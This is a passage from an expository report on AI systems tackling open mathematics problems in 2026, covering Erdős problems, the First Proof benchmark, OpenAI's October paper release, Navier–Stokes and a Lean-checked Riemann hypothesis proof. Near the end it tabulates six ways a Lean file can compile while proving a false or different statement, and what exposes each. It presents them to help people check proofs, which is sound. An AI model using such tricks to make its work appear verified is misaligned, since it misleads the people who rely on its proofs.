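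Tao called the solution "more or less" autonomous, since the model had received some feedback after a first attempt. He added that the literature contained similar results with similar proofs, and that the solution fitted a pattern of AI systems applying existing methods. He also saw a trade-off in the early cases, where the solutions with the least human involvement tended to be short and to follow a standard technique. Barreto likewise told Feng and colleagues that his solutions to 728 and three other problems closely follow earlier human arguments.

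That assessment was soon out of date. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, number 90 on Bloom's list. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős conjectured that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, it is below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. The model found arrangements with more than n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero and arbitrarily large n. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the construction as using number fields and an argument due to Golod and Shafarevich, tools from a distant part of mathematics.

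Nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a simpler version. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it. The same month, Price and Barreto, with Tao and other mathematicians as co-authors, published a solution to problem 1196, which is about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results from its model Astra, including solutions to three Erdős problems.

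These announcements did not list failed attempts, so they give no success rate. To measure one, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 open conjectures fixed in advance. Bloom chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult, each worthy of a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. Every model had one attempt per conjecture, a budget of $300 and no internet access, and only a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation counted. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

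Further attempts, with larger budgets and changes to the set-up, brought Astra's total to five problems at a cost of more than $220,000. One of the five was problem 1, which Erdős dated to 1931 and called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. Powers of two, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In two of four attempts, Astra proved that no fixed fraction works.

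In early August 2026, Bloom's site listed 565 problems as solved and 652 as open, according to Quanta Magazine. Astra's five came after that count. The number of solved problems had grown by roughly 145 since the end of October 2025, but that increase includes human solutions and solutions found in existing papers. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved". Most of that help had been literature searches.

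### First Proof: questions with sealed answers

It would be simpler to start with questions whose answers are known to be unpublished. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tried this in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), releasing ten questions from their own research. Each had a proof of about five pages that had never appeared online or in a talk. The mathematicians posted encrypted answers and published the key about a week later, so nobody could see the answers early and they could not change them afterwards.

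The organizers tried the questions on two public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The best attempts included correct or essentially correct answers to questions 9 and 10. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* credits an internal OpenAI model with about five correct solutions and Aletheia with six that a majority of assessors accepted. There was no formal grading, and entrants ran their own systems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says staff suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it for clearer proofs after hearing from experts, and sometimes picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI also withdrew its claim to have solved question 2.

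According to OpenAI, the model was still in training that week. An early version solved questions 9 and 10, and later versions solved at least three more, in the staff's estimation. This suggests that the training helped, but the prompts also changed over that period, and OpenAI does not say how much of the training was RL.

For the second batch, in June, the organizers ran every system themselves, as *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes. They first gave the candidate problems to several public models and discarded two of the problems. A model had reduced one directly to a known result and found a reference that quickly implied the other. Each of the four systems then had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists judged the 39 submissions, which were labeled with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and two or three specialists reviewed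 each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seventeen submissions passed, covering seven of the ten problems.

Solutions to the third batch, in October, were scored from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer scored lower than no answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives 0.5 as the pass mark and lists the results. The table shows how many of the ten problems each system solved. Most of the systems are harnesses, programs that call a language model many times and check its work.

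| System | Second batch | Third batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil (harness using mainly OpenAI models) | 6 | 9 |
| OpenAI's model alone (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra) | 5 | 7 |
| UCLA Moonshot (harness using ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 5 | not entered |
| Momus (harness using Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1 | not entered |
| MerLean (harness using OpenAI models) | not entered | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic's entry, using Claude Opus 5.5) | not entered | 3 |
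| Humanize (harness using the open-weight Kimi K3) | not entered | 0 |

ProofCouncil's score of six is out of nine because errors on OpenAI's servers stopped it from submitting anything for one problem. Siege declined to answer five problems in the third batch. First Proof (2026) put the cost of the third batch at $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone and $1,888 for ProofCouncil, which produced two more solutions.

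By design, the systems had no finished proof to copy, but a similar proof may still have been available. Richard Schwartz, who wrote Problem 2 of the second batch, adapted it from a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had already published. Three systems solved it by translating his proof, and two of them reused even his labels B, T, D and H without citing his paper. By contrast, ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 5, on a random version of the heat equation, took a different route from the human proof and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees called the proof essentially flawless.

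Citations have improved since then, but only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions in October cited earlier work adequately.

### A test of novelty

These cases suggest a procedure for anyone who thinks an AI system has solved an open problem:

1. Fix the intended statement before looking at the answer, and have someone who knows the problem's history confirm it. A Lean proof does not remove this step. When Adamczewski and Bloom went through the nine Erdős results of DeepMind's later formal search, they found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously resolved.
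2. Search for the result under other names and in other languages, and for more general theorems that contain it. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, and the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it.
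3. Ask specialists, including the people whose work the proof resembles. Outside experts recognized earlier solutions that Feng and colleagues had missed, even though the team had made considerable efforts to search the literature.
4. Compare the date of any known solution with the model's training cut-off, the date after which it saw no new text. Nobody had published a proof of the 68 conjectures by August 2026, so a model with an earlier cut-off could not have memorized one. This says nothing about a model that can search the web, so its search logs need checking too.
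5. Look for an unacknowledged source of the key idea. On question 10 of the first batch, the best AI answer was faster than the method of the question's author, Tammy Kolda, and used an insight she had not seen. She searched for a phrase describing it and found the main idea in an older paper that the answer did not cite.

The last step is the least reliable. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning to check whether it had copied a published solution. But a model can reproduce something it learned in training without any sign of this in what it writes, which they call "subconscious plagiarism".

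Passing all five steps does not prove that a result is new, because a single paper that nobody checked could already contain it. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a curated collection of open problems, dropped a group theory question after a second review found the answer in the literature. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that people also found the remaining new solutions years ago but never thought them worth publishing.

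### Whether a new combination is a discovery

Some mathematicians are reluctant to call a solution a discovery if each of its ingredients was already known, even if it passes every test. Feng and colleagues believe that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult, and that the right expert could easily have solved almost any of them. Bloom says much the same about many other Erdős problems solved by AI, whose solutions were simple modifications of well-known techniques.

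The founders of First Proof argue that proving a well-posed statement is only the last stage of research. Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture only because William Thurston had found a new way to think about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a new way to deform them. No AI result on Bloom's list involves a comparable invention, and the format leaves little room for one because a person has already chosen the question.

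The counterargument is that human mathematicians also work mostly by combining what they know. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a published solution to recombining known techniques in ways that can be legitimate research. They add that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. It is hard to see why such a solution should count as a discovery when a person finds it but not when a model does.

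Solutions that use known tools can differ greatly in how new they are. The solution to problem 652 follows immediately from published results. The unit distance construction also uses known tools, but nobody had managed to apply them to the problem, despite numerous papers on it since 1946. The number of capable people who had tried a problem with the same tools is probably a better guide than the age of the tools. By that standard, most of the problems solved in the winter of 2025–26 were neglected exercises. Bloom singles out the solutions to three problems famous in their fields, the unit distance problem and problems 146 and 183, as a "watershed moment".

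Recombination is also the kind of novelty where there is direct evidence that RL can help, as in the experiment where a small model learned to nest functions more deeply than it had in training. None of the Erdős projects compared a model with its base model, so they do not show how much of the skill came from RL.

It can take experts a long time to work out how new the ideas in a proof are, and counting earlier attempts does not show this. Astra disproved problem 74, on colouring infinite graphs, in all six of its attempts, and a first look suggests that the six proofs contain three distinct arguments. Its disproof of problem 1 builds a sequence of matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero. While trying to understand this disproof, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which he found more natural.

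## OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems at once. The Erdős solutions had mostly arrived one or a few at a time, so specialists could examine each one. Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) that an unreleased internal model had produced the papers, in most cases from a single prompt to a single AI agent. By contrast, AlphaEvolve had needed a database of programs and AlphaProof a tree search. OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained the new model, so outsiders can only infer what RL contributed.

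### One problem in eleven

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the company reported results on about 9% of them. OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried to get its ten August results, but according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that other attempts had failed.

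OpenAI claims that 63% of the 372 results (about 234) completely solve a problem and another 27% (about 100) settle special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Counting only full solutions, the success rate is about 6%. Of the 372 results, 78 are counterexamples. Most of the others are general proofs, which a sceptic cannot check by evaluating a formula at two points, as was possible with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

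The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 million to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

Published counts of the release differ because they come from different dates and cover different things.

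| Date in 2026 | Count |
| --- | --- |
| 21 September | More than 100 long-standing problems resolved by the model so far |
| 6 October | 722 papers on 372 problems |
| 8 October | Three papers withdrawn, which leaves 719, and more than a dozen revised |
| 10 October | Three papers withdrawn, 14 repaired, 42% with a complete Lean proof |
| 12 November | About 45% of the papers with some Lean code |

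The September figure comes from OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and the next figure comes from Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives the corrections up to 8 October and the basis for the 42%. OpenAI said it had formalized 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, so the 42% is a share of the papers, not of the problems. The 45% includes papers whose Lean code covers only part of the argument. A later count gives 377 problems.

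### What the Lean files prove

The November figure comes from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who discussed the Lean files in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the Xena blog. He counted 290 theorems with Lean code, slightly fewer than OpenAI's 300, perhaps because he and OpenAI counted partial formalizations differently. For about 38 of the 290, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem.

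One of these papers claims to prove in full generality Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers that corollary an impressive achievement, but someone who saw only that the file compiled might think Lean had confirmed the whole conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that it had. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete.

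For the other 250 or so, a person still has to check whether the formal statement matches the written one, which is the first of four questions Buzzard recommends asking about any Lean proof. He had no reason to expect failures, but in November nobody had yet checked this systematically. A month earlier, he and six other specialists in formalization had written that many of the formal versions differ from the informal ones, some significantly (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, 2026).

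All three withdrawn papers were withdrawn because of a sign error, and none had a Lean proof. Readers had hardly begun to check the 722 papers, so three withdrawals do not establish that the error rate was extraordinarily low.

An error in one paper can also undermine results in another. One of the most important results concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can determine if any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either of them by 10 October. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be about 86%.

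OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it decided which of the model's answers to publish. If the model wrote 360 correct proofs and 3,640 wrong ones, and a reviewing program accepted all the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones, about 36 of the 396 accepted proofs, or 9%, would be wrong. The real figure could be much lower, since the model may have produced no proof for most of the problems it failed to solve. But the possibility that wrong proofs passed review is a reason to treat the papers without Lean proofs differently from those whose main theorem Lean has checked.

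The same question came up again in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They describe spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof that one such space exists. One is enough to refute the conjecture, but the papers also claim that there are infinitely many, which the Lean proof does not cover.

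### Removing a quarter of the critical strip

The most celebrated paper in the October release concerns the Riemann zeta function. For a complex number s with real part above 1, the function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

and a standard extension defines it for every other s except 1. Leonhard Euler found that the sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^(−s)), for each prime p. The function therefore contains information about how the primes are spaced.

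Mathematicians have a good formula for the approximate number of primes below x. The zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals 0, determine how far the true number differs from it. Each zero with real part β adds a fluctuation that grows roughly like x^β, so zeros with larger real parts cause larger errors. All the zeros that matter here lie in the critical strip, where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all have real part 1/2.

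Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region along the edge of the strip that narrows further up, so they could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The model's 199-page paper proves that no zeros have real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the centre line, the strip also has none with real part below 1/8, so the proof excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip.

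The difference is large for big numbers. There are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰. Ignoring smaller factors, a limit of 7/8 means the formula is off by at most about 10⁷⁰, or one part in 50 million. With a limit of 1/2, as in the full Riemann hypothesis, it is off by at most about 10⁴⁰.

The theorem also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. It rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros very close to 1 that had complicated many theorems about these sequences.

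This is one of the easier results in the release to trust, because a reader can be confident that the theorem is true without following 199 pages of argument. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's human-reviewed definition of the zeta function. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the Lean check.

The proof's originality seems less clear. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, and describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

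OpenAI says the release's best-known theorem did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the result needed far more than three hours of computation. The theorem is therefore poor evidence of what the model can do with one prompt.

### How sharply waves can focus

On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991, and they had a Lean version of the proof the next day. OpenAI published both on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

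The conjecture limits how much waves can concentrate. For example, a spherical shell of sound, 1 metre in radius and 1 centimetre thick, concentrates as it closes in on its centre. The same energy occupies less space, so the height of the wave grows in proportion to 1/radius. When the radius is about 1 centimetre, the wave is about 100 times as high as at the start. It then passes through the centre and spreads out again.

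The concentration in three dimensions is measured by cubing the height of the wave at every point and adding up the results. At the moment of focus, this total is on the order of 100 times its starting value. But that moment is brief, so the average over the shell's trip to the centre is only about five times the starting value. With a shell 1 millimetre thick, the peak is on the order of 1,000 times the starting value and the average is about seven times. The peak grows in proportion to the fineness of the wave, while the average grows much more slowly.

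A single shell is easy to calculate, but any number of waves can cross in any arrangement, and some arrangement might stay concentrated for much longer. The local smoothing conjecture is that no arrangement does so significantly, meaning that as the waves become finer, the time average grows more slowly than any fixed power of their fineness. In other dimensions, a different power replaces the cube.

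This also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture is about sets that contain a needle of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but according to the conjecture it must still have the full dimension of the space. The conjecture is connected to waves because a complicated wave breaks up into small packets, each of which travels along a thin, straight tube. Waves pile up where many tubes overlap, so a limit on how much they pile up also limits how tightly tubes pointing in different directions can be packed. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025.

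### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A month before the October release, OpenAI had used the same model differently. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how thousands of agents solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The model proved that it can. In its solution, a smooth external force acts on a fluid at rest, and a vortex forms that spirals inward, stretches and spins faster as it shrinks.

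The speed can become infinite while the energy stays finite because the energy depends on the volume as well as the square of the speed. If a region shrinks to half its width in every direction and the speed within it doubles, its volume falls by a factor of eight and the square of the speed rises by a factor of four, so its energy halves. The main difficulty for the model was making the enormous terms in the equations cancel precisely enough to keep the external force smooth.

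The search took 88 hours and involved a lot of steering:

1. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, it asked some groups for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a breakdown.
2. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. They found a breakdown there.
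3. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
4. It used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others.
5. When a further-trained version of the model became available, the company switched the agents to it.

The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. Work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, at least 6,500 times as many as the average October result. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). This fits Willison's calculation in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens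 would cost $6.5 million.

GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean and checked it in another 17 hours. Avigad and colleagues have little doubt that the solution is correct, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. Whether it answers the question mathematicians cared about is more debatable. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett writes that it qualifies for the prize only through a controversial loophole. The loophole is presumably that the official wording allows an external force. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

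The source of the ideas is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on related problems, using both Claude and Codex. Their result concerned the Euler equations with an external force, whereas OpenAI's agents solved the version without one. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair published it, and that the proofs differ significantly. It also says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Willison quotes Buckmaster as saying he asked OpenAI whether the model had been trained on their Codex sessions and did not get an answer.

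### What a single prompt can show about training

OpenAI has said little about how it trained the model. Training began on 28 August and was still improving the model in September. Neither the Navier–Stokes announcement nor the October one mentions RL.

The training that began on 28 August was probably a later stage applied to an existing model, and RL is usually a large part of such stages. OpenAI considered the model good enough to try the Millennium problems on 1 September, only four days after training began, whereas developers usually need months to train a frontier model from scratch by next-token prediction. However, the existing model could itself have been new and much better than its predecessors, so the later stage may account for less of the final model's ability.

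OpenAI's earlier work suggests the same. In 2025, a model built by its researchers Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, they describe using general-purpose RL on tasks that are hard to verify, without a proof checker like the one AlphaProof learned from. OpenAI may well have trained the 2026 model this way, but it has not confirmed this.

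The other main piece of evidence is that almost all of the model's results came from one agent and one prompt, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) also reports. If a lone agent can solve a problem without a database of earlier attempts or ideas from other agents, the ability seems to lie in the model's trained weights. According to eWeek, Alpöge said that a public Claude Fable model reproduced about half of OpenAI's August results from a generic prompt. This gives the view some support, because it suggests that the results did not depend on a special arrangement at OpenAI. But another AI system had already solved those problems, so they were not a fair sample of open problems.

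Three hours of reasoning is itself a search, since a model can try an approach, find that it fails, and try another while answering a single prompt. A 50-page paper might contain 50,000 tokens. If the model generated between 1 million and 20 million, it wrote 20 to 400 times the length of the paper, and much of the excess was presumably failed attempts. Best-of-N sampling makes each attempt separately, whereas a model reasoning at length can use what it learned from earlier attempts, but both methods use more computation to raise the chance of success.

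In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Xiaolei Wu recalls trying many times to get ChatGPT to settle whether Thompson's group F, a famous object in group theory, is amenable. OpenAI's new model proved that it is not. Wu guessed that he had lacked either the newest model or enough tokens, which leaves open whether better training or more search made the difference.

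I think the reply refutes the claim that no search took place, but the model's weights are still part of the explanation. Extra tokens help only if the model can tell a promising approach from a dead end and avoid mistakes over a long argument. RL can improve both skills because it rewards whole attempts that end in a correct answer. A modest gain in accuracy at each step can make a complete proof far more likely, as the earlier example of a 20-step proof showed.

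Even if the ability lies in the weights, both next-token prediction and RL shaped them. Separating their contributions would require comparing the model before and after RL, as Yue and colleagues did with small models. OpenAI has published no such comparison.

Repeated runs would also help clarify what a 9% success rate means. The model could reliably solve 9% of the problems and never solve the rest, or it could have a 9% chance of solving each problem. In the second case, ten attempts at every problem would solve about 61% of them, and many of the published results would depend heavily on luck. The announcement gives the number of problems attempted but not the number of attempts at each.

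The release also does not specify what the training rewarded, or whether the training problems included any closely related to the 4,000. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Leech and colleagues object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces", since they are compressed accounts of the attempts. The summaries can show which ideas the model tried, but they omit most of the dead ends that would show how much searching the model had to do.

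### Proofs that few people can read

The results astonished many mathematicians. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that Alex Kontorovich, chair of the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said one of the proofs would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal". Wu found that the list included almost all the major open problems in his field.

The papers themselves got a cooler reception. Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the problems, wrote after a first glance that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality" and that checking and digesting them would take months. He criticized OpenAI for naming no authors, not submitting the papers to journals, and not explaining how it chose the problems. He also complained that it had not shared its failure rates, which is only partly fair, since the figure of 4,000 gives an overall rate. But without knowing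 how OpenAI chose the 4,000, nobody can say how the model would do on a different set.

Avigad and colleagues call the mathematics astonishing and important, but they describe most of the write-ups as impenetrable. They contrast the release with OpenAI's earlier work on the unit distance problem, which other mathematicians understood and built on.

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton (2026) call the release "industrial pollution" in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They argue that human attention is limited, so a flood of unread proofs makes the valuable ones harder to find. They are applying an argument they made with Alan Perlis in 1979, that people come to believe a theorem through a social process in which mathematicians read a proof, criticize it, generalize it and absorb it into their own work.

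DeMillo and Lipton's argument is more convincing about whether people understand a proof than about whether the theorem is true. Nobody needs to absorb the zero-free strip proof to know that its nine-line statement holds. Mathematicians also read some of the papers quickly. Within two days, Roman Sauer had recognized one of his own techniques, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, in the solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative". But DeMillo and Lipton's objection applies in full to the papers that have neither a Lean proof nor a reader like Sauer, because nobody yet has a good reason to believe them.

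OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study before the release. The company has promised better citations and explanations in future and says it will fund workshops on the major results.

Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026), posted the day before the release, took the opposite approach. It refutes two assumptions that computer scientists had used to argue that many other problems can't be solved much faster. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and the assumption was that no method could lower the exponent. The other assumption was that no method could lower the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places, which takes about n³ steps with a simple method. The paper lowers the exponents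 to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

The saving has no practical value. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n², and halving the number of steps would take a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. But the assumptions ruled out any reduction in the exponent, so even this tiny one refutes them.

An internal Anthropic model produced the proof. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, she and Alman then simplified it and strengthened the result before posting the paper. Two experts had therefore worked through the argument before readers saw it.

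This approach is hard to extend to hundreds of results. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in Claude's attack on AES. At that pace, checking all 372 problems in OpenAI's release would take one person about 62 years. The model had been in training for less than six weeks when OpenAI published them.

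## The Riemann hypothesis proof: checking 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In October, OpenAI's model had excluded zeros of the zeta function from a quarter of the critical strip. The new proof shows that every zero in the strip lies on its centre line. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. Within a day, other people had confirmed that the proof was correct, although nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

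The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and can be stated without the zeta function. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, compares the primes with a random model in which each whole number x above 1 is prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. According to the hypothesis, the true number of primes up to n never differs from the model's average by much more than √n. For n = 1,000,000, the model gives about 78,627 primes on average and the true number is 78,498, a difference of about 129, while √n is 1,000. Counts like this can support the hypothesis, but only a proof can establish it for every n.

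### Six weeks of guided work

Claude had already tried to resolve the Riemann hypothesis and failed. In August, Anthropic reported that the model, when asked to resolve it, had instead improved a related result. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then examined the improved result.

The successful attempt is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields, which are number systems such as arithmetic modulo a prime. To set an upper limit on the number of points on a curve, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated root at every point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats. If each point is a root repeated ten times, the curve has at most 100 points, compared with 1,000 if the roots did not repeat.

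A derivative detects a repeated root. For example, (x − 3)² is zero at 3, and so is its derivative, 2(x − 3). Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was unclear what could replace repeated roots in a proof about ordinary primes. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the note released with the code, in which Alpöge credits Claude with the answer, a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries, and each lift in the chain imitates one repetition of a root. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, a suggestion Alpöge expected would by itself make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". When X is 1,000,000, the chain has 1,000 lifts.

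He describes his part as combining two ideas in a simplified setting and then steering the work to the matching situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline covers 41 days, from OpenAI's announcement of a result involving a "Stepanov determinant" on 6 October to the generalized hypothesis on 16 November. In other accounts the work took months, perhaps because he and Claude had already been working together on other mathematics.

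Little is public about how Anthropic trained the model. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes it only as an internal AI model. Its training may have included RL on Lean proofs, ordinary mathematics or both. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". His prediction would fit RL with verifiable rewards, but he is reasoning from the result, not from any description of the training.

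His other point is stronger. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test more often than any other problem, and a week before the release forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035. That makes it harder to argue, as a sceptic could with earlier results, that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

People used to write formal proofs by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines. At that rate, 17 million lines would take nearly 700 work-years.

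On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to the theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The code is more than 13.4 million lines long and follows a 1995 account of the proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. It covers prime exponents from 17 upwards, and an earlier Lean proof covers the smaller ones. By 9 November, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic could produce such a proof in 30 hours.

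Kevin Buzzard, who has a £1 million grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem over five years, checked the code. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he writes that mathematicians learn essentially nothing about the theorem from it, because he was already 99.9% sure the proof was correct. The code did show that AI agents can translate thousands of pages of difficult mathematics into Lean within days.

Nobody had read the Riemann proof when Alpöge released it, whereas specialists had studied the Fermat proof for three decades before anyone formalized it. All the evidence for the Riemann proof came from the Lean code, so the checks on that code mattered far more than they did for Fermat. Large formalizations can go wrong. In May, Meta researchers claimed to have formalized 26 textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reports that the result was full of errors.

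### Six files that compile and prove nothing

In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny wrote six tiny Lean files to show what can go wrong. All six compile, but five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the sixth seems to prove that 1 is a prime number.

| Trick | What exposes it |
| --- | --- |
| Declare 2 + 2 = 5 to be an axiom | The list of axioms |
| Leave the proof unfinished, with a placeholder | A warning and the list of axioms |
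| Use a number system whose only number is 0 | Reading the statement |
| Change the meaning of the plus sign | Reading the definitions |
| Define primes without requiring them to be at least 2 | Reading the definition |
| Switch off the kernel's check | Running the kernel again on the stored proof |

No kernel can detect the three tricks that can only be found by reading the files, because each of those files contains a valid proof of a true statement that is different from the one it appears to prove.

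Eight days before the Riemann release, Buzzard listed four questions on the Xena blog. They cover all these tricks and the danger of a bug in the kernel. The people who checked Alpöge's code worked through the questions in public. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported the results in a joint statement of 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

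### Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean?

Buzzard's example is a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

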